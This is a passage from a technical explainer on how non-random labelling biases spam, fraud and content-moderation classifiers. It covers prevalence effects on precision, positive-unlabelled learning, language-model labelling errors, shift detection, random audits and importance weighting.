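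People can rarely check this formula on data that a detector has collected, because they don't know which items are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case in finance where they could. Their detector searched for economic announcements using sudden moves in US stock futures prices, and official calendars showed which detections were real announcements. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates.

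| Dates searched | Number of dates | Share with a real announcement | Items detected | Share of detected items that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs report) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation figures) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 81.7% |

Someone who had tested the detector on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. It was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted. The prediction was this close partly because Huang and colleagues entered the detector's recall on each set into the formula, and that recall fell from 90% on the first set to about two-thirds on the others. But even with 90% recall throughout, the formula would have given 23%, which is much closer to the actual precision than 95% is.

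A test with hardly any negatives gives almost no information about the false-positive rate. A balanced spam test is better, but still weak. If a filter flags none of 1,000 legitimate test messages, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be 0.3%. If 0.1% of messages were spam and the filter had 90% recall, that rate would mean a precision of only 23%.

Dalton and colleagues say that the prevalence of phishing in older datasets is unrealistic, which makes detectors look better than they are. They therefore built test sets with five prevalences between 0.05% and 5%.

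### A second loss on top of the first

A change in prevalence affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate, whereas a spurious regularity can change all three. Suppose the 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate came from test messages that analysts collected in the same way as the training messages. In the provider's mail, known campaigns make up only half of all spam. The filter catches 90% of those messages but 30% of the rest, so its recall is 60%. It has also learned to treat a harmless word as a sign of spam, which raises its false-positive rate to 3%.

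| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 50% spam | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| All mail, 1% spam, if recall and false positives were unchanged | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| All mail, 1% spam, with the spurious regularity | 60% | 3% | 16.8% |

The provider can predict the fall in precision to 47.6% if it knows the prevalence, and it can raise the filter's threshold to trade some recall for precision. It can't predict the fall to 16.8% from its test set. It also can't identify the cause from the 16.8% figure alone, because the original filter would have about the same precision if only 0.2% of mail were spam.

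### Learning from positives and an unlabelled pool

Many teams have no confirmed negatives. Users report spam, but few confirm that a message is legitimate. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on the labelled positives and an unlabelled pool that contains both classes.

Most PU methods rely on an assumption that Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalised in 2008. The labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so every spam message has the same chance, c, of getting a label. Legitimate messages never get one. It follows that

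P(S=1 | x) = c × P(y=spam | x)

A team can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict which messages have labels, then divide its output by c, the share of spam that users report. If users report 20% of all spam, and 6% of messages with certain features have a spam label, then 30% of messages with those features are spam. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) attributes the assumption's popularity to this use of ordinary classifiers.

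The share of spam that users report, c, is hard to estimate. If 6% of all messages are labelled as spam, it could be that 30% are spam and users report a fifth of them, or that 6% are spam and users report them all. The data would look the same in both cases. One solution is to assume that some recognisable kind of message is always spam, so that the labelled share within that group equals c.

Focused sampling breaks the main assumption, because spam from a known campaign is much more likely to get a label than other spam. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker assumption, "selected at random", in which a positive's chance of getting a label may depend on some of its features. In Rubin's terms, the labels are still missing not at random, because only positives ever get them.

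*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) shows how to train a classifier when the propensity of each positive, e(x), is known. If e(x) is 0.25, one labelled spam message stands for four, and the other three are in the unlabelled pool, where the training program counts them as legitimate. The method gives the labelled message a weight of 4 as spam and adds a copy of it as legitimate mail with a weight of −3, which cancels the three hidden messages. On average, the loss equals the loss on fully labelled data.

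The propensity e(x) is usually unknown. If it could take any value for any message, nobody could tell whether a message is unlabelled because it is legitimate or because nobody looked at it. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the class does. Their program alternates between estimating how likely each unlabelled example is to be positive and refitting two models, one for the class and one for the propensity.

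On eight datasets, this method ranked significantly better overall than two methods that assumed a random sample of positives. Treating the whole pool as negative also sometimes beat those two methods. But the test was much easier than spam detection. The researchers generated the selection themselves and gave the program the features it depended on. Positives made up at least 11% of every dataset, and each positive had at least a 20% chance of being labelled. Spam from an undiscovered campaign has no chance of being labelled (a propensity of zero), so no labelled message can represent it.

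Published comparisons may also overstate how well PU methods perform. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many of them are tuned on validation data that includes known negatives, which a team with only positive and unlabelled examples doesn't have.

### Spammers react to the filter

Spammers change their messages to get past filters, whereas a rare disease doesn't change because doctors have learned to diagnose it. If a filter blocks messages with the word "calendar", spammers can switch to another word within minutes, while legitimate senders go on using it. The rule then catches no spam but still blocks legitimate messages. Spurious regularities are especially easy to evade because the spammer never needed the word. A link to a fake login page is harder to give up because the scam depends on it.

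*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* builds a fraud detector around this difference. The detector looks for patterns that organised fraudsters can avoid only by working on a smaller scale or by bearing the cost of spreading out their withdrawals. It doesn't train on labels, and it worked in a case where only about 10% of the labels were available. The claim that evasion would be expensive is based on reasoning about the fraudsters' costs.

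Blocking spam also changes the next labelled set. If a provider samples only the mail it delivers, the campaigns its current filter blocks disappear from the training data. A new filter may then fail to recognise those campaigns, and they can return. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by sampling rejected ads as well as ads users saw.

Attackers can interfere with the labels directly. Some phishing sites use cloaking, showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. The dataset then contains a harmless page labelled "phishing". Dalton and colleagues reduce this risk by opening each page in a real browser, from varied internet addresses, within minutes of a report.

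Faster updates give attackers less time. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, retrieve relevant information and put it in a language model's prompt, so the model can use it without retraining. Google can enforce its rules against a new kind of violation within days, they report, but somebody still has to notice the violation first.

### Two systems at Google

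*Grale* (Halcrow, Moşoi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google system that builds graphs for semi-supervised learning, and tests it on hundreds of millions of YouTube items. Labels came from past enforcement, so items that YouTube had removed for breaking its rules counted as abusive, and active items counted as safe, including any abuse that nobody had found.

Grale trains a model to predict whether both items in a pair are abusive. Comparing every pair would be impossible, so a hashing step first groups items that are likely to be similar, and the model scores only pairs within a group. High-scoring pairs become links in the graph. In one test, the researchers used 25% of the abusive items as seeds and scored every other item by its strongest link to a seed. They trained the model on older data and tested it on newer data, as in real use.

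When only the most reliable links were kept, 37% of abusive items had a neighbour, compared with 2.3% of safe ones, so most abusive items could not be reached through a link. If 1% of items were abusive, 86% of the items with a neighbour would still be safe, so a link is useful evidence of abuse only if it leads to a known abuser.

The paper's main result is that Grale increased recall by 89%. Of the abusive items compared, content classifiers found 47.7%, hand-written rules found 5.3%, and Grale found the remaining 47.0%. These shares sum to 100%, so the comparison seems to include only abuse that at least one method found. True recall would also count the abuse that all three missed.

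Grale's contribution is still large, given that the content classifiers checked every item first. Halcrow and colleagues say that those classifiers miss much of the abuse in new trends absent from their training data. Once someone labels a few examples of a new trend, Grale can spread the label to similar items without retraining. About 74% of the items Grale caught were old, compared with 28% of those the content classifiers caught.

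The newer system, from Kumar and colleagues, looks for search ads that are offensive only in combination with the query. An ad for a revealing party dress may be harmless until it appears in a search for children's clothes. People labelled an initial set of ads. The team then linked ads with similar images or landing pages in a graph, spread the "offensive" label along the links, and used the results to find borderline cases. Human raters labelled several thousand of these. The team trained a large Gemini model on the human labels, then used it to pseudo-label billions of examples for training a smaller, faster filter.

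In a live test, the new filter reduced the number of offensive query–ad pairs by more than 80%, at the same false-positive rate as the old one. Kumar and colleagues used another Gemini model to judge the results, designed differently from the one that produced the pseudo-labels. When its judgements differed from those of human experts, a panel agreed with the model more often than with the experts. The two Gemini models could still make the same mistakes. The search for borderline cases also starts from known offensive ads, so it may miss new kinds of offence.

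The filter blocks about one offer in 10,000. Every false alarm is a blocked offer, so the filter's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in the precision example. The low rate is possible partly because earlier filters have removed most of the obvious cases.

### Can language models label enough random messages?

Language models have made labels much cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of each day's views that go to rule-breaking content. A language model does most of the labelling, at about 5% of the cost of human review. A spam team could use one to label a million random messages and might no longer need to search for examples of spam.

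Suppose 0.1% of a million messages are spam, and the model has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly labels 900 messages as spam and wrongly labels 9,990 legitimate ones as spam. About 99% of all its labels are right, but 92% of its spam labels are wrong. For half of the spam labels to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Current models may not be that accurate. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single review by a trained person, using experts' labels as the standard. The table shows the differences in percentage points for two of Pinterest's policies.

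| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False-positive rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False-positive rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

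Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, but a rate can't be negative, so the single reviewer's false-positive rate on policy A must have been at least 2.7%, and Gemini's at least 6%. These test items probably include more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, and newer models may do better. On *Safety-Flag* (2026), a moderation benchmark, general-purpose models averaged a 32.9% false-alarm rate. Four models built for moderation had lower rates but could miss more harmful content outside the categories they were designed for.

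The mistakes are also systematic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" or a related word. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven models in the study had this bias. A stricter threshold didn't remove it, and labelling a sample again changed only 2.4% of Haiku's decisions, so averaging repeated runs would not remove it either. A classifier trained on these labels would probably learn to treat "you" as a sign of toxicity, even if the comments were a random sample, though Yue and Vance did not test this.

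If a team knows the labeller's error rates, it can correct the total. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, in which m is the share of items that the model labels positive:

true prevalence = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the spam example, m is 1.089%, and the formula returns the correct 0.1%. But if the team believes f is 1.05% when it is really 1%, the estimate falls to 0.044%. Even a correct estimate doesn't identify which 900 of the 10,890 spam labels are right, so it doesn't produce a clean training set.

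People could check all 10,890 flagged messages. That would be far less work than reading a million, but the labelled examples would again be selected non-randomly. The confirmed spam would include only spam that a language model detects, and the confirmed legitimate messages would include only those it wrongly flagged. To learn about the 100 spam messages that the model missed, the team would also need to check some messages it didn't flag.

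Pinterest's sampling method gives everything that users viewed some chance of entering the daily sample, but favors content with a high risk score. The analysis accounts for these unequal chances. The scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. For a class with 0.1% prevalence, a tenfold increase would mean about 100 positives among 10,000 labels instead of 10. In a simulation, the setting that relied most heavily on the scores produced a sample with 20% positives, but it made the uncertainty in the prevalence estimate almost three times as large as a moderate setting did, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled dominated the result.

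Many companies send only some of their content to a language model. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video platform on which a small model filters out the videos it classifies as low-risk and passes the rest to a large one. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which heuristics choose candidate ads and group similar ones. A language model reviews one ad per group, and its decision applies to the others, so a mistake on that ad affects the whole group. The model doesn't review ads that the heuristics pass over.

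### Which conditions make the bias worst?

The following order, from most to least harmful, is a judgement, because the evidence comes from different tasks and models.

1. Some kinds of spam have no chance of a label. More labels from the same source can't help, and neither can any weight. Silcock and Löwe's experiment supports this, because even random additions left their model much worse at recognising hatred of the groups missing from its starting set.
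2. People use a feature to choose examples of one class but not the other. Algebra shows that this creates a false link between the feature and the class, and the 500 random tweets about football and sport showed a classifier acting on one.
3. The model influences its own future labels. In experiments, FixMatch amplified the bias of a skewed labelled set, but the evidence on bank alerts is mixed.
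4. Spammers adapt. Halcrow and colleagues saw content classifiers miss new trends, but the claim that spurious regularities are the easiest to evade is an argument about costs.
5. The class is rare. Its effect on precision is a mathematical fact, which Huang and colleagues confirmed on real data. Its effect on what the model learns is indirect, because rarity forces teams to search, and rests mainly on argument. A direct test would keep the search method fixed and vary only the prevalence.
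6. A language model supplies the labels. Experiments have measured its systematic errors, but the harm to a filter trained on those labels is still an inference.

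## How can the bias be detected when the test set was chosen the same way?

A team would normally test its filter by cross-validation. The team divides the labelled set into, say, five parts, trains the filter on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. This catches ordinary overfitting but not a pattern created by how people chose the examples, because that pattern is present in all five parts.

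Cross-validation estimates the error rate among examples with S=1, while the provider needs the error rate over all its mail:

overall error = P(S=1) × error on labelled messages + P(S=0) × error on unlabelled messages

In the "calendar" example, 100 of 100,000 messages have labels. Cross-validation therefore measures the error on 0.1% of the messages and gives no information about the error on the other 99.9%. Using it to choose between models can also do harm, because it favours whichever model relies most on the spurious regularity.

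### A model that works only on tested patients

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained networks on electrocardiograms from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The networks predicted which patients would receive a stent or bypass within 10 days, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. Patients who had not been catheterised had no such label, so the researchers checked the predictions against serious heart problems or deaths within 30 days. Among these patients, the AUC was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

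The two results are for different outcomes, which could explain part of the drop. But another model, trained at a Chinese hospital to recognise acute blockages, had an AUC of 0.71 for the same outcome in the same untested patients, so the ECGs did contain useful information about it.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to illnesses that an ECG can't show. Suppose 5% of patients have such an illness. When the ECG looks normal, doctors test 60% of the patients who have it, because of their symptoms, and 2% of the others. Among patients with normal ECGs, 61% of those tested are ill, compared with 2% of those not tested. Suppose also that doctors test 80% of patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their symptoms, and that 45% of this group are ill. A model trained on tested patients will predict a higher risk of illness when the ECG is normal, and the same pattern will appear in any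 held-out sample of tested patients. Among untested patients, however, illness is more common in those with abnormal ECGs.

### Telling labelled examples from unlabelled ones

The team has the features of the unlabelled pool, so it can train a second classifier to predict S, whether a message has a label. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out messages means the classifier found no difference between labelled and unlabelled messages. A high AUC means their features differ, and the features the classifier relies on show how.

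The table applies this check to three earlier examples, using only the feature that guided the labelling. The spam rates are for messages with an attachment, messages with the word "calendar", and all messages, respectively.

| How messages got labels | AUC, labelled against unlabelled | Spam rate, labelled set | Spam rate, all mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers favoured attachments | 0.91 | 30% | 30% |
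| Analysts searched for "calendar" spam | 0.74 | 95% | 1% |
| Recipients reported spam among identical-looking messages | 0.50 | 53% | 10% |

The AUC is highest in the one case where selection left the spam rate unchanged, and it is 0.5 in a case where selection raised the rate fivefold. From a high AUC, the team can learn where to look but not whether anything is wrong there. A low AUC is evidence against covariate shift, but not against other kinds of shift.

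Teams also measure how far feature distributions differ between labelled and unlabelled examples. The population stability index (PSI), common in banking, divides a feature's values into ranges and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of labelled and unlabelled examples in each range. Banks often treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. The PSI for "calendar", which appears in 52.5% of labelled messages and about 5% of the pool, is about 1.4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. PSI and the KS test usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss changes in how features combine. A classifier can detect those changes, as can measures that cover many features at once, such as the central moment discrepancy used on graphs.

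With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Sportisse and colleagues propose a likelihood ratio test for whether some classes are more likely to get labels than others. Such a test has to infer the classes in the pool from the features, so it relies on a model of how features and classes are related. In the last row of the table, where all the messages look alike, the features would give the test no information about the classes.

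### Why features alone are not enough

The distance checks and the classifier that predicts S use only the features and the record of which examples have labels. They therefore give the same result for two mail collections with the same features and the same messages labelled, even if the unlabelled messages are all spam in one and all legitimate in the other.

The same limit applies to monitoring a model while its labels are pending. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested this on 590,540 online card transactions. Solozobov trained a fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored a combined measure of its scores, its uncertainty and 52 features over five later periods. Adding noise to three features changed the measure noticeably in every period. Relabelling a growing share of frauds as genuine, with the features untouched, did not change it in any period. Yet by the last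 period the model's F1 was 0.008, compared with 0.142 without relabelling. In the study of 1.37 million loans that cites the supply-chain example, Solozobov again found exactly zero change when only the labels changed.

These two failures were inevitable because the monitors received identical inputs, so the failures don't show how often such changes happen in practice. A detected shift is also not necessarily harmful. In the first period, the monitors reacted to the added noise even though the model's F1 was 0.179, practically the same as without noise (0.178).

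Some tools estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a filter gives 5,000 messages a 95% chance of being spam, the tool estimates that about 4,750 of them are spam. For the "calendar" filter, the true number is 50, because its probabilities are correct only for the labelled set. The provider could detect the error if it knew roughly how common spam was. If about 1% of its 100,000 messages are spam, at least four in five of those 5,000 must be false alarms. This check would miss a filter that flags the right number of messages but the wrong ones.

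### Features that predict the class too well

A team can also list the words or features most strongly tied to each class. Wiegand and colleagues did this and found "football" among the words linked to abuse. This requires no new labels, but someone has to judge which links make sense.

Researchers often overlook such problems. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and spurious correlations were present in 20%. The second figure may be too low, because some papers didn't try to explain their models' decisions and the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems, and the papers discussed only 22% of these instances in their text. The 30 papers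 were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading the review's list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of sampling bias on Android malware detectors. About 80% of the apps in a large public collection come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese app stores. The researchers therefore combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the test with malicious apps from Google Play instead. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for one detector and from 88% to 73% for another, while accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The address "play.google.com" was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app.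 Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to recognise, so the detectors' use of an app's origin may not explain the whole drop.

Removing a suspicious feature shows how much a model depends on it. Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using entries to a programming competition. Many competitors paste the same template into every entry, including parts they don't use. Deleting the unused code from the test files cut accuracy by 48%, so the programs had relied heavily on it. When the researchers also deleted it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the programs could do nearly as well without it.

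It can be harder to tell what a neural network relies on. In a dataset of code snippets, Arp and colleagues found that 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in snippets without a vulnerability. They suspected that a network trained on this data used such artefacts, and an explanation tool ranked number placeholders among its most important inputs. But the placeholders had replaced the actual numbers, so the network couldn't read the buffer sizes directly. At the same false-positive rate, a linear classifier based on short word sequences found 96% of the vulnerabilities and the network found 82%, which is better evidence that the network had learned only simple patterns.

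### Another dataset or a later period

A test set that another team selected differently can reveal a false rule. If that team had collected spam from user reports, much of it would not contain "calendar", and the filter would miss it. But definitions and platforms change along with the selection, as in the cross-dataset tests of abuse detectors, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes. If both teams searched for the same words, a good result is only weak evidence that the filter hasn't learned a false rule.

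Testing on a later period reveals patterns that stop holding, such as the wording of a finished campaign, but not patterns that the labelling process keeps recreating, as it would if analysts searched for "calendar" again next month. It also prevents a model from training on information from the future, which is one form of data snooping. Arp and colleagues found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of the papers they reviewed.

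### A random audit

To find out how the filter performs on messages that nobody chose to label, the team has to label a random sample of them. If it draws the sample from all its mail and labels every message drawn, it can use the results to estimate the filter's performance on the target distribution without any assumption about how the original labels arose.

A simple random sample contains little spam, so sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately is more efficient. If the filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages, for example, one sample is drawn from those 1,000 and another from the remaining 99,000.

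| | Messages | Checked at random | Spam found | Estimated total spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 990 | 5 | 500 |

Half of the flagged messages are spam, so precision is about 50%. The filter catches about 500 of an estimated 1,000 spam messages, so recall is also about 50%.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because each of the five missed messages stands for 100. The 95% interval for the expected count is about 1.6 to 11.7, so the filter may have missed between about 160 and 1,170 spam messages. Since it caught 500, its recall could be anywhere from 30% to 76%. Checking four times as many unflagged messages and finding 20 that were spam would narrow that range to between 39% and 62%. Even if the team had found no spam among the 990, the filter could have missed about 300 messages, which would put recall at 63%.

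Sampling the two groups separately helps precision more than recall. A simple random sample of the same size, 1,190 messages, would include about 12 that the filter had flagged. If half of those were spam, precision could be from 21% to 79%. With 200 flagged messages, half of them spam, the range is 43% to 57%.

If the team already suspects a feature, a much smaller audit is enough. Among 50 random messages that contain "calendar", the filter would predict that about 48 are spam, and the team would probably find that one or none are. Once the team suspects a feature, it can therefore expose false alarms by checking far fewer messages than it would need to expose missed spam.

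### Evaluation while labels are pending

A reviewer can usually recognise spam by reading it, but may have to wait for the cardholder to confirm whether a payment was fraudulent. Prati and de Faria (2026) studied how missing and late labels distort evaluation in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They used 284,807 real card transactions and simulated a bank that learns the outcome of every payment it approves but of only a random 10% of those its model flags.

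Recall measured on the labelled payments was about 0.42 too low, because most of the frauds without labels were ones the model had caught. Suppose a model catches half of all frauds, and the labelled set includes a tenth of the caught frauds and all the missed ones. Recall then appears to be 9%. With alert feedback, measured recall is too high instead. If the bank labelled only flagged payments, the labelled set would contain no missed frauds and recall would appear to be 100%.

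Prati and de Faria replaced each missing label with a fraud probability calibrated on labels that had already arrived. This reduced the error in recall to 0.01 when labels arrived immediately, but only to 0.14 when they arrived late. Without the random 10%, the bank would have no labels to check the probabilities for flagged payments.

Delay alone seems to do less harm to recall. Recall depends only on positives, so a delay that affects all of them equally mainly makes the estimate out of date. Over 200 simulated runs in which positives took much longer to confirm than negatives, Prati and de Faria found an average error of almost zero. In a single run of a related simulation with similar delays, recall appeared to be 0.86 when it was really 0.71, but that gap may have been mostly chance.

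Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how a model will perform in a hospital that has no labels. They give more weight to a labelled patient's prediction error if similar patients are common in the new hospital or rarely get labels, and combine this with a model that predicts the error from the patient's features. In a test with real intensive-care records but simulated outcomes and labelling, the combined method gave the least biased estimates for three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the original hospital. Every method they compared became biased when a hidden variable affected both the outcome and who got a label. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that a team can't check for this directly from the data it has.

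A random audit avoids that problem, but its results go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank can't guarantee a limit on current fraud among automatically approved payments without some assumption about the pending labels. They could all turn out genuine or all fraudulent, and the data so far would be the same. Deng therefore assumes a maximum rate at which the risk can rise. If an audit finds no fraud, the number of payments it must cover is at least

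n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ))

Here α is the highest acceptable fraud rate and δ is the accepted chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below α. The allowance ρ is the assumed daily rise in risk multiplied by the average age of the audited payments. With α at 2% and δ at 5%, the bank needs to audit 149 payments if the risk can't have changed and 299 if it may have risen by one percentage point. With α at 0.1% and no change in risk, it needs 2,995. The bank needs more payments if it finds any fraud in the audit or tests several thresholds. If ρ is as large as α, no number of payments is enough.

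Deng simulated such audits on three sets of real transactions and one synthetic dataset. For online payments with labels three days late, auditing 10% of payments meant people had to review 23% of all payments. The figure rose to 27% with a 5% audit, because there was less evidence to justify automatic approval, and to 38% with a 30% audit, because the audits took up so much of the reviewers' capacity.

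The assumed rise in risk mattered even more. With a 10% audit, the system could handle 84% of these payments automatically if the risk could not rise, but only 5% if it could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. In one case, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were frauds, or 1.3%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.91%, just below the 2% limit, but the audits were 15 days old on average, so allowing for a rise of even 0.01 points a day would have put the bound above the limit. Deng also tried to estimate a realistic rise from past audits, but they were so sparse that the typical upper bounds were 8 to 16 times the acceptable fraud rate.

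## Can weighting or modelling the selection process repair the damage?

If the provider knows how likely each message was to get a label, it can undo the selection by counting. A labelled message that had a one-in-twenty chance stands for twenty messages like it, so the training program counts it twenty times. This is inverse-propensity weighting, a form of importance weighting. It works because, for any features x and class y, S equals 1 with probability P(S=1 | x, y), so dividing by that probability cancels the selection on average:

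average of S × loss(x, y) / P(S=1 | x, y) = average of loss(x, y)

The left side needs labels only where S is 1, and the right side is the loss over all mail. The table applies the weights to the 1,000 identical-looking messages, 100 of which are spam. Recipients' reports produced 95 labels for these messages.

| | Labelled | Propensity | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
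| Legitimate | 45 | 0.05 | 20 | 900 |

The weighted set is 10% spam, as it should be. Zadrozny proposed discarding examples instead, keeping each with a probability proportional to its weight. That would keep all 45 legitimate messages and about 5 of the 50 spam messages, so the smaller set is also 10% spam. It can be used to train any learning algorithm and for testing, but it contains only about half of the labels.

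Some models need no weights if labels are missing at random. Zadrozny tested this on a standard dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected as older people. As the training set grew, logistic regression, which models P(y | x) directly, came to perform as well as it did when trained on unbiased data. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, got worse as the biased training set grew. When labels are missing not at random, even a model of P(y | x) needs weights, and the right weights are much harder to find.

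### Where would the propensities come from?

If labelling depends only on the features, the provider can estimate the propensities by counting. Under the attachment rule, reviewers labelled 1,000 of 10,000 messages with attachments, so the propensity is 0.1, and the provider doesn't need to know the classes of the other 9,000. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) proves that, for a family of methods that includes support vector machines, slightly wrong estimates change the model's error by an amount at most proportional to the error in the weights. Stronger regularisation tightens this limit. Estimates are least reliable for rare kinds of message, and *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) uses a bound that depends on how often the rarest kind appears.

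Estimating propensities from features fails when labelling depends on the class. All 1,000 messages in the example look alike, so each gets an estimated propensity of 0.095. The weights are therefore equal, and weighting leaves the labelled set at 53% spam. The provider could instead try different propensities for spam and legitimate mail and check that the weighted counts add up to 1,000, but many pairs of propensities pass that check.

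| Assumed propensity, spam | Assumed propensity, legitimate | Implied spam | Implied legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 500 | 500 |

All of them fit the data equally well. One solution Zadrozny points to is recording whatever drove the selection, for unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. A fraud team working from a bank's tip could mark every account the tip pointed to, including those the team never checked. If the choice of which accounts to check depended only on that mark, the team could again estimate the propensities by counting. But it has to keep these records while labelling, because it may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards.

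### Messages with no chance of a label

An example with a propensity of zero would need a weight of 1/0, so Cortes and colleagues assume that every example could have been selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that the standard corrections share this assumption.

In the "calendar" example, analysts labelled all 50 spam messages with that word, none of the other 950 spam messages, and 50 of the 99,000 legitimate messages. The correct weights are 1 for the labelled spam and 1,980 for the labelled legitimate messages. Applying them lowers the spam rate among messages with "calendar" from 95% to the correct 1%, so the filter would stop blocking calendar invitations. But the weighted set contains no spam without the word, so the filter would learn that the spam rate among messages without it is zero, when it is also 1%. The filter would therefore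 still rank messages with "calendar" as the most suspicious. The weights add up to 99,050 messages, leaving out the 950 spam messages that nobody looked for.

Very small propensities cause a milder version of this problem. A message with a one-in-1,000 chance of being labelled gets a weight of 1,000, so a few odd messages can dominate training. Capping the weights prevents this but brings back some of the bias.

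### Why neural networks can ignore the weights

Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had mostly disappeared. Networks trained with different class weights then agreed on test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

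Weighting examples has little lasting effect on a network that can fit every training example. Once the network classifies an example correctly, the standard classification loss falls roughly as e^(−z), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. A weight of 20 has about the same effect as lowering the score by 3, since 20 × e^(−z) ≈ e^(−(z−3)). That matters while scores are around 3 or 4, but the network keeps increasing its scores during training, and a difference of 3 hardly matters once they are very large. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear classifier on separable data, training leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes, and counting an example twenty times doesn't move that boundary.

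The argument applies only if the network can fit all its training examples. It couldn't fit the 1,000 identical messages, so the weights would work there. But real messages differ in small details, which a large network can memorise.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network parameters restored some of the importance weights' effect, but the size of that effect then depended on the strength of the penalty. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions, much as it helped the large models in the experiments with celebrity photographs. The weights' effect can also fade slowly during training. The language model BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data, but when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore stop while the weights still affect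 the predictions.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the failure of importance weighting to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as 1/z. With this tail, a weight changes the ratio between scores instead of adding a fixed amount, so its effect persists as scores grow. They proved that a linear classifier trained with the standard loss has an error of at least one-eighth in a simple setting with severe class imbalance, while the error with the new loss and suitable weights can approach zero.

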